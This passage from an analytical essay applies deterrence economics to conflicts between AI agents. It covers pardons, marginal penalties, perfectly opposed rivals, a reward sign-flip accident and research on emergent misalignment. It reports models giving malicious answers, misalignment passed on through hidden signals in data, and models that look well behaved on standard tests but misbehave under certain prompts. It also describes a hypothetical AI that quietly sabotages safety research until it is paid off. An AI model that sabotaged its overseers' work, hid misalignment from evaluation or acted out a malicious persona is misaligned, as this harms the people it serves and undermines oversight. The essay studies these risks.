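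A weaker agent could face a similar choice if its followers may cause some harm even when it tries to restrain them. If the winner will punish it for every injury, restraining them makes punishment less likely but doesn't rule it out. The agent can avoid punishment entirely if the winner will punish it only for failing to restrain them, so a lower maximum punishment can be enough to deter it.

The threat also weakens if the winner might punish agents that have done nothing wrong. The 1970 essay *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) points out that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces what an innocent person would lose by committing one. Suppose the ceiling is 134 and there is a 0.2 chance that the winner will inflict the full punishment even if the weaker agent does no harm. Doing harm then raises the chance of punishment by only 0.7, from 0.2 to 0.9.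 The extra expected penalty is 0.7 × 134 = 93.8, which is less than the gain of 100, so the weaker agent does the harm. A winner that hated the weaker agent for its goals and would make it suffer however it behaved couldn't deter it at all.

One response is to give potential wrongdoers more to lose. Shavell (2005) considers laws that require people to hold enough assets or insurance before they take up a risky activity, since people who could do more harm than they can pay for take up such activities too often. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly suggests that the prospect of retaliation might deter future agents from making threats if all of them stayed vulnerable enough or disliked risk enough. A winner can make a larger punishment possible by promising the loser something valuable if it does no harm, provided that the loser believes the promise.

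### A penalty for each further harm

A ceiling of 134 is high enough to deter the weaker agent. Within that limit, the winner might threaten a single penalty of 134 for any harm, however small, or a penalty of 1.2 for each day of harm. The table gives the weaker agent's expected value under each threat.

| Days of harm | One penalty of 134 | 1.2 for each day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −119.6 | −0.08 |
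| 50 | −70.6 | −4 |
| 100 | −20.6 | −8 |

Under both threats, the weaker agent does best by never starting. The threats have very different effects once it has done a day of harm, perhaps because a subordinate disobeyed orders or because it didn't believe the threat until then. With a single penalty of 134, each further day of harm adds 1 to the agent's expected value and nothing to its penalty, so it does best to continue for the remaining 99 days. With a penalty of 1.2 for each day of harm, each further day gains the agent 1 but raises its expected penalty by 1.08, so it does best to stop at once.

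The daily charge is an example of marginal deterrence, keeping a further penalty in reserve for each further harm so that the offender always has a reason to stop. Stigler described the opposite situation, in which the law executes people for minor assault as well as for murder, and so gives someone who has committed an assault no reason to stop short of murder. A thief who would lose a hand for stealing $5 might as well steal $5,000. Bentham also thought that punishments should discourage someone set on an offence from doing more damage than it requires.

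The drawback of grading is that the daily charge makes a first day of harm only slightly worse than restraint, whereas the single penalty makes it extremely unattractive. If the weaker agent thought its chance of punishment was 0.8, the expected charge would fall to 0.96 a day and the agent would do harm throughout the window. The winner could prevent this by using the whole ceiling and charging 1.34 a day, which would deter any agent that put its chance of punishment above about 0.75.

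The charge should also depend on the amount of harm, not just the number of days. An agent that could do 3 units of harm in a day would still do it if the expected charge were 1.08. A charge of 1.2 per unit would deter it, but over 100 such days the charges would total 360, far above the ceiling.

According to *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992), some people will commit an offence whatever the threat, and penalties that rise steeply with the harm encourage them to choose a less harmful one. This result assumes that offenders are equally likely to be punished whichever offence they choose. If the authorities can put separate effort into catching each kind of offender, the argument for steeper penalties no longer holds. The three-step game fits the assumption of equal likelihood quite well, because the chance of punishment is mostly the chance of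 losing the contest, which doesn't depend on which harm the weaker agent has chosen.

Grading punishment by the amount of harm can prevent some harm even if the punishment cannot exceed 60. Suppose the winner announces that it will overlook the first 50 days of harm and impose a penalty of 1.2 for each day after that. The penalties for the last 50 days would total exactly 60. The weaker agent does harm for 50 days and then stops, because another day would gain it 1 but add 1.08 to its expected punishment. With a single penalty of 60 for any harm, it would have continued for all 100 days.

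*Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1994) reached a comparable result for governments, which have to pay for monitoring and punishment. When people can choose how far to go in a harmful activity, the law should permit a range of very minor acts and save its penalties for worse ones. But fifty days of deliberate cruelty is not minor, and a winner might find openly permitting it intolerable even if it couldn't prevent it.

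### When harm has already begun

Suppose the ceiling on punishment is 60, and the weaker agent has already done harm for 60 days, with 40 days left. The winner announces a punishment of 1 for every past day. That reaches the ceiling, so the winner can't threaten any more punishment for the next 40 days. If the agent carries on, it gains 40 and receives no further punishment.

The winner could instead offer to pardon the first 60 days if the harm stops now, and threaten the full punishment of 60 if it continues. Carrying on for 40 days would gain the agent 40 but bring an expected punishment of 54, so it would stop. To avoid the weakness of a single penalty, the winner could punish each further day by 1.5. The expected punishment would be 1.35 a day, and the total threatened over the remaining 40 days would still be 60.

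The weaker agent keeps the 60 units it gained from the past harm whether it stops or not, so that gain has no bearing on what it should do next. Its choice depends only on the future. The general rule is that a threat can stop further harm when

p × R > F,

where R is the punishment still in reserve and F is the value to the weaker agent of the harm still to come. The reserve is the ceiling minus whatever punishment the agent expects even if it stops now. At the start of the harm window, no harm has happened and the whole ceiling is in reserve, so this is the same as Becker's rule. By day 60 the two can give opposite answers. The most the winner can threaten, an expected 54, is far less than the 100 that the agent gains from the whole window but more than the 40 it could still gain.

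The winner can punish some of the harm already done. To prevent the last 40 days of harm, it needs a reserve of more than about 44.4, so it could impose a penalty of 15 for the first 60 days and keep 45 in reserve, since 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, which is more than 40.

An early pardon may not work. After 20 days, the weaker agent can still inflict 80 days of harm, and an expected penalty of 54 isn't enough to make it stop for good. The pardon becomes effective after day 46, when the remaining harm is worth less than 54 to the agent. Waiting makes the agent easier to persuade but leaves less harm to prevent.

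A weaker agent that expects a pardon from the beginning has less reason to hold back. With the same ceiling of 134 and a charge of 1.2 a day, the agent does no harm if it has no prospect of a pardon. If it is certain that the winner will pardon the first 60 days, it can do harm on all of them and come out 60 ahead. Without a pardon, the expected charge for those 60 days is 0.9 × 72 = 64.8, so even an 8 per cent chance of a pardon makes the harm worthwhile. With a charge of 1.34 a day, the chance would have to be above 17 per cent.

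The loss is smaller when the winner couldn't have prevented the early harm. With a single penalty of 60 and no pardon, the weaker agent does harm for 100 days and ends with 46. If it foresees a pardon on day 60, it does harm for 60 days and ends with 60. Both sides prefer the second result. But a winner that overlooked the first 50 days of harm and penalized the rest would have faced 10 fewer days of it than with the pardon.

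A winner might try to limit the damage by offering a pardon only once, without warning. But if the weaker agent ignores the offer on day 60, the winner has the same reason to repeat it on day 61, when 39 days remain. An agent that expects another offer every morning can keep doing harm until the last day. The pardon works only if the agent thinks this offer may well be the last and believes the winner will keep its word after the contest, when the agent can no longer do any harm.

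### Three meanings of "outweigh"

Bentham wrote that punishment should outweigh the profit of an offence, comparing two things that matter to the offender when deciding whether to act. In this sense, a threatened penalty of 134 outweighs 100 days of harm if it leads the weaker agent to choose restraint. The victims' suffering is not part of the comparison, so the same threat would be enough even if each day of harm caused them 1,000 units of suffering, as long as it was worth only 1 to the agent.

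Punishment may also outweigh harm by giving the wrongdoer what it deserves. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer in proportion to their wrongdoing, whether or not punishing them prevents anything. Suppose that each day of harm deserves a punishment of 1. The weaker agent then deserves 100 for using the whole window, but a penalty of 100 wouldn't deter it, because the expected penalty is only 90. With a 0.15 chance of punishment, deterrence would take a penalty of more than 666, over six times what the agent deserves. A winner that never punished the agent more than it deserved might therefore have to accept some harm that it could have deterred.

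The retributive view explains why a pardon can seem wrong even when it works. The agent that has done 60 days of harm goes free because it could still hurt people for another 40. Many people would think that unjust even if they understood the consequences. Retributivism also protects the weaker agent, because it forbids the winner to punish an innocent agent to frighten others. And it gives the winner a reason to punish after the harm is over, when deterrence no longer does.

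However, a winner that insists on the deserved penalty of 60 for the first 60 days will use up its reserve and leave the victims unprotected for the remaining 40 days. A retributivist could accept the pardon as the lesser evil, or accept the smaller penalty of 15 for harm already done as a compromise. Becker treated vengeance, deterrence and compensation as partly contradictory aims that a system of punishment generally cannot achieve together.

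In the third sense, punishment outweighs harm if it lowers total suffering. This is the hardest test to pass once the harm is done, because punishing a torturer doesn't reduce what the victim has already suffered. The punishment adds to the total unless it prevents other suffering.

In Becker's model, society tries to minimise the sum of the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the losses from the punishments it carries out, including the offenders' own losses. He puts the social loss from torture at slightly more than the loss to the person who suffers it, so nearly all of the loss falls on that person.

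In Becker's model, net damage is the harm to others minus the offender's gain. That would be a strange way to assess cruelty, because if the weaker agent enjoys a day of harm exactly as much as the victims hate it, the net damage is zero. Stigler doubted that society places any positive value on the pleasure people get from murder, rape or arson. Polinsky and Shavell observe that excluding such gains would mainly strengthen the case for deterrence, possibly enough to justify preventing the harm altogether.

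To compare total suffering, suppose that each unit of harm causes the victims 1 unit of suffering, each unit of punishment causes the loser 1 unit, and the loser's pleasure doesn't count. Using a common scale is a large assumption. If the winner makes no threat, the weaker agent does harm for 100 days and the total is 100. If the winner threatens a single penalty of 134 and the threat works, the total is zero. If the threat fails and the winner carries it out whenever it wins, the expected total is 100 + 120.6 = 220.6.

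The threat therefore lowers suffering overall only if it works often enough. In this example, it has to deter more than about 55 per cent of the agents that would otherwise do harm. If the victims suffered 1,000 units instead of 100, the figure would fall to about 11 per cent. A threat that often fails can still reduce suffering if the harm it prevents is far worse than the punishment.

Either the first sense or the third can hold without the other. A threat that always works involves no punishment. Polinsky and Shavell find this for a rule that imprisons people only if they are at fault, because a long enough sentence deters everyone it would apply to, so nobody serves it. But a threat that works on most agents still leads the winner to inflict suffering on the rest, in addition to what their victims have already endured. If the ceiling is 60 and 60 days of harm have already passed, a pardon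 that stops the harm leaves the total at 60. Punishing the past harm leads to 100 units of harm and an expected 54 of punishment, or 154 in total.

People who give priority to reducing suffering therefore have a reason to be wary of threats, including threats made in response to wrongdoing. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, written from this point of view, says retaliatory threats are about as worrying as extortion. A willingness to use them can escalate a conflict until both sides are much worse off, and an opponent may be unable to tell preparations for retaliation from preparations for an attack. The same essay says that legal prosecution and similar retaliation help keep extortion fairly rare. People who hold this view can therefore still support punishment, depending on how likely the threat is to work and how much suffering would follow if it failed.

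Becker argued that governments should use fines whenever they can, because a fine transfers resources and uses up almost nothing beyond the expense of collecting it. Prison uses up the offender's time and other resources. A winner could similarly take territory, computing power or wealth from the loser instead of causing it pain. This might deter the loser just as well, with much less added suffering if the threat failed.

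Fines also have a limit, as Becker acknowledged, because offenders who do enormous harm usually can't pay for it. This problem is severe for an agent that would lose all its property in defeat anyway. The winner could use the loss of property as a threat only if it let a loser that had done no harm keep some.

### Punishment by a friendly superintelligence

The LessWrong argument about a torturing AI and a rival friendly to its victims relies on this kind of penalty. The torturer's expected loss is a millionth of its space, which could come from a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting a friendly AI that would take a thousandth of that space.

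An expected penalty of a millionth of the misaligned AI's space can still deter torture, because Becker's rule compares the penalty with the gain, which may be even smaller. Suppose the AI wants space for some purpose unrelated to people, and torturing them would be worth as much to it as a billionth of its space. The expected penalty is then 1,000 times the gain, so the AI refrains. The gain could easily be this small, because a civilisation on one planet takes up a tiny part of what such an AI might control.

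The argument works for an AI that is almost indifferent to torture, but it fails for one that values suffering for its own sake, which would torture the most. An AI that would devote all its space to causing suffering would lose a millionth of its project if it went ahead and the whole project if it refrained. To deter it, the expected penalty would have to be nearly everything it had.

The torturer in the forum's scenario has a further motive: it expects its policy of torture to make its own existence more likely. The forum user thinks it very plausible that this advantage could be worth more than the millionth. If the forum's majority is right that the AI would gain nothing from the torture, almost any penalty would deter it.

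The penalty must also be one the misaligned AI could avoid by behaving well. If the friendly AI would seize the space from any misaligned rival to put it to better use, a rival loses nothing extra by torturing, and the punishment ceiling is zero. For deterrence to work, the friendly AI would have to leave a harmless rival with more than it left a torturer.

The chance of punishment is also in doubt. The user suspects that the expected loss is far less than a millionth. Misaligned AIs might greatly outnumber friendly ones and join forces to defeat them, losing little themselves.

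The user suggests that even if the two AIs were too far apart to meet, each might use part of its own region for something the other values, because it expects the other to reason the same way. The misaligned AI could then lose only what the friendly AI had set aside for it, so the punishment could be no greater than the value of that concession. The misaligned AI would also have to trust that the concession existed, with no way to check.

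If the two did meet while the torture was still going on, the friendly AI would face the same choice as the winner on day 60. If it took everything from the torturer as punishment for past harm, the torturer would have no reason to release the people it still held. Offering to let the torturer keep part of its space could free them, but other misaligned AIs that expected such an offer would have less to fear from starting to torture people.

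## The case that a completely opposed rival cannot be deterred

A threat of punishment works only if a loser that has done no harm can expect better treatment than one that has. If the two agents' goals are strictly opposed, the winner has no reason to treat a harmless loser any better, so the weaker agent has no reason to hold back.

### Why no threat or deal works

The proof uses backward induction. When goals are strictly opposed, the weaker agent's utility is always the negative of the stronger agent's, given a suitable choice of scale. Once the contest is over, the harm already done is fixed, and the winner picks the treatment with the highest utility for itself, which is also the worst one available for the loser. The loser gets this treatment whether it has done 100 days of harm or none, so the winner has no further penalty to threaten, and the punishment ceiling is zero.

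Suppose the winner gains 40 by destroying the loser and taking its resources, 35 by taking the resources and using 5 worth of them to make the loser suffer, and nothing by leaving it alone. For the loser, these outcomes are worth −40, −35 and 0. The winner always destroys the loser, so the loser ends with 100 − 40 = 60 if it uses the whole harm window and −40 if it does no harm. Threatening the loser with suffering can't deter it, because it already expects destruction, which it considers worse.

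In the earlier game with ordinary opposed goals, the threat failed because the winner would drop it when the time came. Here it fails even if the winner can bind itself. Suppose the winner announces a treatment t(h) for every amount of harm h and can't change its mind. If u is the weaker agent's utility, then

max over h of u(h, t(h)) ≥ max over h of [min over t of u(h, t)].

The left side is what the weaker agent gets under the announced rule, and the right side is what it gets from a winner that treats it as badly as possible. No rule can lead to worse treatment than that, so announcing one can't leave the weaker agent worse off than having no rule. Because the two agents' goals are completely opposed, the rule can't leave the winner better off either.

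Promises fail for a similar reason. To make the weaker agent refrain from inflicting 100 units of harm, the winner would have to treat it at least 100 units better than it otherwise would. The winner would then end with at most 40 − 100 = −60, the same as if it endured all the harm and destroyed the weaker agent afterwards. Any deal that one agent preferred to this outcome would be worse for the other.

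In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) set the same limit on nuclear deterrence. He argued that it requires a mixture of conflict and common interest, and so doesn't apply to complete antagonism. He also pointed out that a threat of massive destruction may deter an enemy only if it also implies a promise to spare an enemy that complies. He thought pure conflict would arise only in a war of complete extermination. Even bitter enemies usually both want to avoid some outcome, like the crash in Chicken, and this doesn't require similar values.

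### How a small shared interest restores deterrence

The proof requires the goals to be opposed on everything, including the loser's own fate. A winner's dislike of inflicting suffering doesn't by itself make deterrence possible, because a perfect opponent likes whatever the winner dislikes and would welcome its own torture. But if the loser dislikes torture too, both agents want to avoid it. The winner can then threaten to torture the loser for being cruel, since it would rather not torture a harmless one.

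The same reasoning applies when punishing the loser also leaves the winner worse off. If the punishment hurts the loser more than the winner's setback pleases the loser, both sides would be better off without the punishment, and the winner can use it as a threat.

The loser may also care about its own survival. Suppose it values survival at 120 and the winner loses 5 by sparing it. Restraint followed by survival is then worth 125 to the loser, because it also values the winner's loss at 5. A hundred days of harm followed by destruction is worth 100.

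Even a small shared interest can be enough to make deterrence possible. Suppose a weaker agent wants the reverse of everything the winner wants, except that it slightly dislikes its own pain. An ordinary agent would count a certain long punishment as a loss of 10,000. This one gives its pain 2 per cent of that weight, so it loses 200. The winner loses 50 by carrying out the punishment, which the weaker agent counts as a gain, so its net loss is 150. Suppose also that the winner is certain to win and would leave a harmless loser alone.

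| Almost strictly opposed goals | Stronger agent does not punish | Stronger agent punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent refrains | 0, 0 | −150, −50 |
| Weaker agent does harm for 100 days | 100, −100 | −50, −150 |

If the weaker agent expects punishment for harm and none for restraint, harm is worth −50 to it and restraint is worth 0, so it refrains. With a 0.9 chance of defeat, the expected punishment is still 135, more than the 100 it would gain from the harm. Without its slight dislike of pain, the punishment would be worth 50 to it and would encourage the harm.

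Deterrence fails if the dislike is too small. At 1 per cent, the punishment leaves the agent only 50 worse off, so the winner would have to make it more than twice as long. At 0.5 per cent, the agent's pain exactly cancels its pleasure at the winner's loss. If a longer punishment increases both in proportion, no length will deter the agent. A rival can therefore be impossible to deter without being a perfect opposite, but it has to be very close to one.

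The winner must still convince the weaker agent that it would accept the loss of 50. Schelling noticed the same difficulty in disciplining children, where a punishment may hurt the parent as much as the child. A strictly opposed winner would not be reluctant to do its worst, but since it would do so anyway, it has no further harm to threaten.

### How rare exact opposites are

Ten outcomes can be ranked in 3,628,800 different orders, and only one of them exactly reverses a rival's ranking. Strict opposition therefore requires a very specific set of goals, though this count doesn't estimate its probability, because real goals aren't drawn at random.

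An AI that wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would compete with people for matter and energy, but it would have no interest in their pain and would want its factories to survive. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, argues that most simple goals would lead a powerful AI to rearrange the universe in ways that merely killed everyone. To bring about a fate worse than death, it would have to single out the outcomes that people find especially terrible, which are far fewer than those that kill everyone.

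The exact opposite of an agent can be hard to define. Suppose an agent wants others like itself to thrive. Its opposite wants others "like itself" to suffer, but "itself" could refer to the original agent or to its opposite.

The counter-argument is that a goal completely opposed to human values, though unlikely, may be very close to one that people are trying to build. Describing human values from scratch would take an enormous amount of information, but if an AI already contains a complete description of them, V, a single minus sign gives −V. Yudkowsky accepts that such goals are rare among all possible goals, but he worries about designs that could reach them through one mistake.

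### Sign errors and reversed preferences

Researchers at OpenAI made a small version of this mistake in 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they describe asking people to compare four continuations of a passage of fiction and choose the most positive and happy one. They trained a *reward model* to predict these choices, then trained a language model to write continuations that it would score highly. A penalty for straying too far from the original model kept the text natural. With ideal training, the probability of a continuation y is proportional to

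ρ(y) × exp(r(y)/β),

where ρ(y) is its probability under the original model, r(y) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1 and two equally likely continuations have rewards of 2 and −2, training raises the probability of the better one to about 98 per cent. Reversing the reward while still favouring natural text gives the worse one 98 per cent instead.

A bug in a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Flipping the reward alone would usually have produced gibberish, but with both flipped, the model learned to write natural language with negative sentiment. The instructions told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon produced nothing else, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting all raters stop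 a training run that is going wrong.

The accident is good evidence that a sign error can produce a fluent system instead of a broken one, but much weaker evidence about rivals with opposed goals. The error reversed a rating of short passages of fiction, and that rating covered a tiny part of what people value. The model had no evident plans for the future and didn't try to protect its new goal from correction.

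Smaller reversals are common in training data. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that people often mark the worse of two answers as the better one. Such mistakes usually weaken a preference without reversing it. If 80 per cent of people prefer answer A and a random 20 per cent of labels are flipped, A still gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent of the votes. Random errors reverse the result only if they affect more than half the labels. But the paper assumes that the chance of a flip depends on the pair of answers, so errors could reverse preferences on some topics but not others.

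A reversal trained in one narrow field can also spread to others. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) examined reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of answers from either medicine or finance, with labels that favoured harm. The models came to prefer harmful answers to general questions as well. A control model, trained to favour the politer of two sound medical answers, showed no such preference. A reward model that prefers harm could then be used to train other systems to produce it, though a general preference for harmful answers is still far from an exact reversal of human values.

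### Models that become broadly malicious

Since 2025, researchers have found that language models can turn malicious without any sign error. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman. On a selected set of questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The figure for the later GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent.

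Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the intention the training examples imply. A model that learns to slip flaws into a user's program may also be learning to play a character who wishes people harm.

Other findings support the view that such a character is already present and easy to bring out. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found a "persona" pattern in one open model's internal activity before the harmful training began. Blocking the pattern throughout training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the model without the harmful training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites research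 in which different harmful datasets moved models in nearly the same internal direction, and a later argument that models learn to be broadly malicious more easily than they learn to give bad answers on only one subject. If that is right, the rarity of malicious goals among all possible goals is little reassurance, because models trained on human writing start out close to one kind of malice.

Developers might not notice the change. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that a model can pass on misalignment through sequences of numbers, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations such as 666. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that some models seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled their coding examples.

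None of this shows that the models had stable goals. A perfect opponent would choose the worse outcome at every opportunity, but GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only about one time in five. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

Models trained on harmful data don't describe themselves consistently. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained one model separately on six kinds of harmful data. The versions trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports advice chose a description of a misaligned AI as the closer match to themselves in at least 96 per cent of trials. The versions trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the description of an aligned AI, although they also gave many harmful answers. All six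 versions gave more harmful answers when the researchers scored the worst of ten attempts at each question instead of a single attempt, so the harm varied from run to run.

Researchers can also partly undo the change. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) induced misalignment in 40.7 per cent of a model's answers, then lowered the rate to between 20.8 and 24.2 per cent by pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites the criticism that training only on narrow data does not realistically represent how developers train a whole model.

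The experiments make it more plausible that careless training could produce an AI with a general tendency to cause harm. But they measure what a model writes in answer to questions, which is a poor guide to whether it would give up something it wanted to hurt someone, or hold back under threat.

### How training might produce spite

A lasting desire to hurt others would be more dangerous than an occasional malicious answer. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches s-risks, counts vengefulness, hatred of particular groups and a general wish to harm others as spite. It describes four ways training might favour such desires.

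Spite can make threats more believable, since others may give in to an agent that seems willing to suffer to hurt them. It can also help an agent win when training rewards relative success. Suppose two agents have scores of 10 and 12, and the first can lower its own score by 1 to lower its rival's by 4. It then wins by 9 to 8. Training that keeps only the winner would select the first agent, even though both scores fell.

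An AI might also learn spite by imitating vengeful people or by overgeneralizing a useful habit during training. An agent trained to deter cheats by punishing them might come to value punishment for its own sake and become crueller than deterrence requires. If its threat of endless retaliation works so well that nobody cheats during training, it never carries out the threat, so it never learns that the punishment is excessive.

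Evidence from human behaviour is mixed. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, few people have a general preference for imposing large costs on others unconditionally, but a desire to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. People sometimes take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence.

Most spiteful agents would still care about themselves, so a winner could deter many of them. Suppose the weaker agent does harm only out of spite and values each unit its rival loses at s units of its own. A hundred days of harm is worth 100s to it. Under the punishment described earlier, it loses 200 units and the winner loses 5, so its net loss is 200 − 5s. If defeat is certain, the threat works when 200 − 5s is greater than 100s, so s must be below about 1.9. This punishment would therefore fail only if the agent valued its rival's losses nearly twice as much as its own.

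The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests rewarding agents for their absolute scores, using fewer zero-sum contests, and removing spiteful examples from training data. It isn't confident that these measures would work, because early motives may not survive into an advanced AI's final goals and nobody can yet predict reliably which ones would. Other agents might also offer worse terms to an AI they knew to be free of spite, though the group expects this effect to be small. The group identifies training methods worth avoiding but doesn't show that any existing system has a stable spiteful goal.

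### Keeping a design away from its catastrophic reverse

Yudkowsky proposes that developers keep the design of an AGI far from any design that would produce a *hyperexistential* catastrophe, meaning an outcome worse than everyone's quick death. This precaution doesn't depend on predicting which error will happen. An AGI that contains a full description of human values is too close to such a design, because a reversed sign would make it seek the worst possible outcome. An extortionist could also use the description to work out which threat against the AGI would be most effective.

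One apparent remedy is to add a decoy. Developers could give the AGI the goal U = V + W, where W makes the existence of a piece of paper with a certain meaningless number on it the worst thing that could happen. If an error then reversed U, the AGI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper. Everyone might die, but the AGI would have no reason to torture them. An extortionist would likewise threaten to produce the paper instead of hurting people. (Surrogate goals, a related proposal, use a harmless decoy specifically to divert threats.)

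Yudkowsky objects that the AGI would have a reason to remove the decoy. Nobody would produce the paper except because of W, so the AGI could best prevent its production by building a successor without W in its goals. If a sign error later reversed V, there would be no decoy to divert the successor. Developers might instead choose a decoy event that would happen naturally at least once, so that deleting W wouldn't prevent it. They would have to set its weight carefully, or the AGI would neglect everything else to stop the event.

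Yudkowsky prefers to leave the dangerous information out of the AI. An early AGI could carry out limited tasks and avoid any effects its operators hadn't approved. It wouldn't need a description of fates worse than death, so reversing its goals wouldn't lead it to pursue one. If it learned from examples, people could label both death and anything worse simply as "bad". The labels mattered in the 2019 accident, where the instructions singled out sexually explicit text for very low ratings and the reversed training led the model to produce it.

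A reader of the essay on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, pointed out a drawback of the precaution. An AGI that can't distinguish death from something worse won't care which happens if it has to choose between them, and it wouldn't help a severely ill person who was begging to die. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they hate, since valuing freedom from pain means preferring it to pain. This is a serious problem for language models, which learn from human writing full of detailed descriptions of what people fear most.

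## The case for a settlement with the side that expects to lose

Unless the two agents' goals are strictly opposed, the stronger agent can also stop the harm by offering the weaker one something to keep. Take again the weaker agent that has done 60 days of harm and has 40 days left, and suppose carrying on is worth 40 to it. The stronger agent values preventing those 40 days at 400, because it cares about the victims far more than the weaker agent enjoys hurting them. It promises to leave the weaker agent a territory worth 45 to that agent if the harm stops now. The weaker agent thinks it has a 0.9 chance of getting the territory, so the promise is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 to it. It stops because this is slightly more than the 40 it would get from carrying on.

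If each unit that the loser keeps costs the winner one unit, the winner gives up 45 to avoid a loss of 400. It could afford to offer much more, and it may have to if the weaker agent doesn't trust it. The promise must be worth more than 40/q, where q is the weaker agent's estimate of the chance that it will be paid. If q is 0.5, the winner has to promise more than 80. If q is 0.1, it has to promise more than 400 and might as well put up with the harm. (Whether a winner would have any reason to keep its word is a separate problem.)

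A promise can work when the largest punishment the winner can threaten is too small to deter the weaker agent. If that maximum were 30, the expected punishment would be 27 and the weaker agent would carry on. Promises also do less damage when they fail. A winner that carries out a failed threat makes the loser suffer as well as the victims, but if the weaker agent turns down a promise, the winner keeps the territory.

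A settlement is possible only if the weaker agent wants something the winner is willing to give. An agent that valued nothing but suffering would settle only in exchange for suffering, so the winner would have to permit some cruelty later to prevent more of it now.

### What each side gains by compromising

Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that agents with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* adds that a compromise can give each side a larger share of what it wants than its share of power.

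Even before counting the costs of war, a settlement can be better for both sides than fighting if they care most about different things. Suppose they are fighting over two regions and the stronger agent has a 0.9 chance of winning both. It values the north at 90 and the south at 10, while the weaker agent values the north at 40 and the south at 60. Before those costs, fighting is worth 90 to the stronger agent and 10 to the weaker one. If they agree that the stronger agent will take the north and a fifth of the south, it gets 92 and the weaker agent gets 48. If both had valued the north at 90 and the south at 10, a division could have been better for both only by sparing them the costs and risks of war.

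Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, apply similar reasoning to people and human-level AI systems with conflicting goals. They argue that the two sides would by default be in a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to attacking each other. For example, each side might get a payoff of 3 if neither attacks and 1 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

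In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems some of the legal rights that companies have: to make contracts, own property and sue those who wrong them. They argue that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection the law gives some animals, would have little effect alone. Economic rights would let people and AI systems make many small trades over a long period, and Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from this to be far greater than those from war. They defend the rights as a way to keep people safe, not as something owed to the AI systems.

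Suppose trade is worth 0.5 per period to each side, both have a discount factor of 0.9, and an attack ends all trade. The trade is worth 5 in total, which raises the value of peace from 3 to 8. A side that expects peace no longer gains by attacking, because an attack is worth only 5, so peace is now an equilibrium. But a side that expects to be attacked still gets 1 by attacking and 0 by holding back, so war remains an equilibrium too.

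The prospect of trade helps an agent less if it expects to be overpowered. If both sides know when the stronger one will stop needing the weaker one, the remaining trade will eventually be worth less than the 2 that a surprise attack gains over peace. Each side will then want to attack before the other does. The weaker agent therefore needs something lasting to sell, or a guarantee that doesn't depend on its usefulness.

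### Deals with AI systems that expect to be replaced

In June 2025, Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposed paying AI systems that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take over. In its hypothetical example, an AI company is using a model called CoCo-Q in March 2028. CoCo-Q would like to seize power but knows it would fail, so it mostly does as it is told but quietly sabotages safety research. Its successor, released that December, eventually takes over. If the company had made a deal with CoCo-Q, it might have learned enough not to release the successor.

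CoCo-Q is a weaker agent with little time to act, though the harm it can do is sabotage rather than torture. Its alternatives to a deal are poor. If it relied on a later AI, that AI would have to take over and then choose to serve CoCo-Q's goals, which may be quite different from the later AI's own. CoCo-Q could try to shape its successor's goals, but it would have to work in secret, and the company had failed at the same task while working openly. CoCo-Q can negotiate with people, but not with an AI that doesn't exist yet.

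Under the proposal, the company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI would stop its sabotage, demonstrate how it had been deceiving people and reveal any security flaws it knew about. The foundation would hold most of the money until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept the deal.

Suppose an early AI has a 1 per cent chance of gaining control of the future, a later AI has a 30 per cent chance, and people have the remaining 69 per cent. If the early AI cooperates, it gives up its own chance and the later AI's chance falls to 20 per cent, which leaves people with 80 per cent. In return, people promise the early AI a twentieth of the future's resources if they stay in control. The promise is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4 per cent of those resources to the AI, or 2 per cent if it thinks people are only 50 per cent likely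 to keep their word, which is still twice what it could expect without a deal. If people do keep their word, their own expected share is 76 per cent, compared with 69 per cent without a deal.

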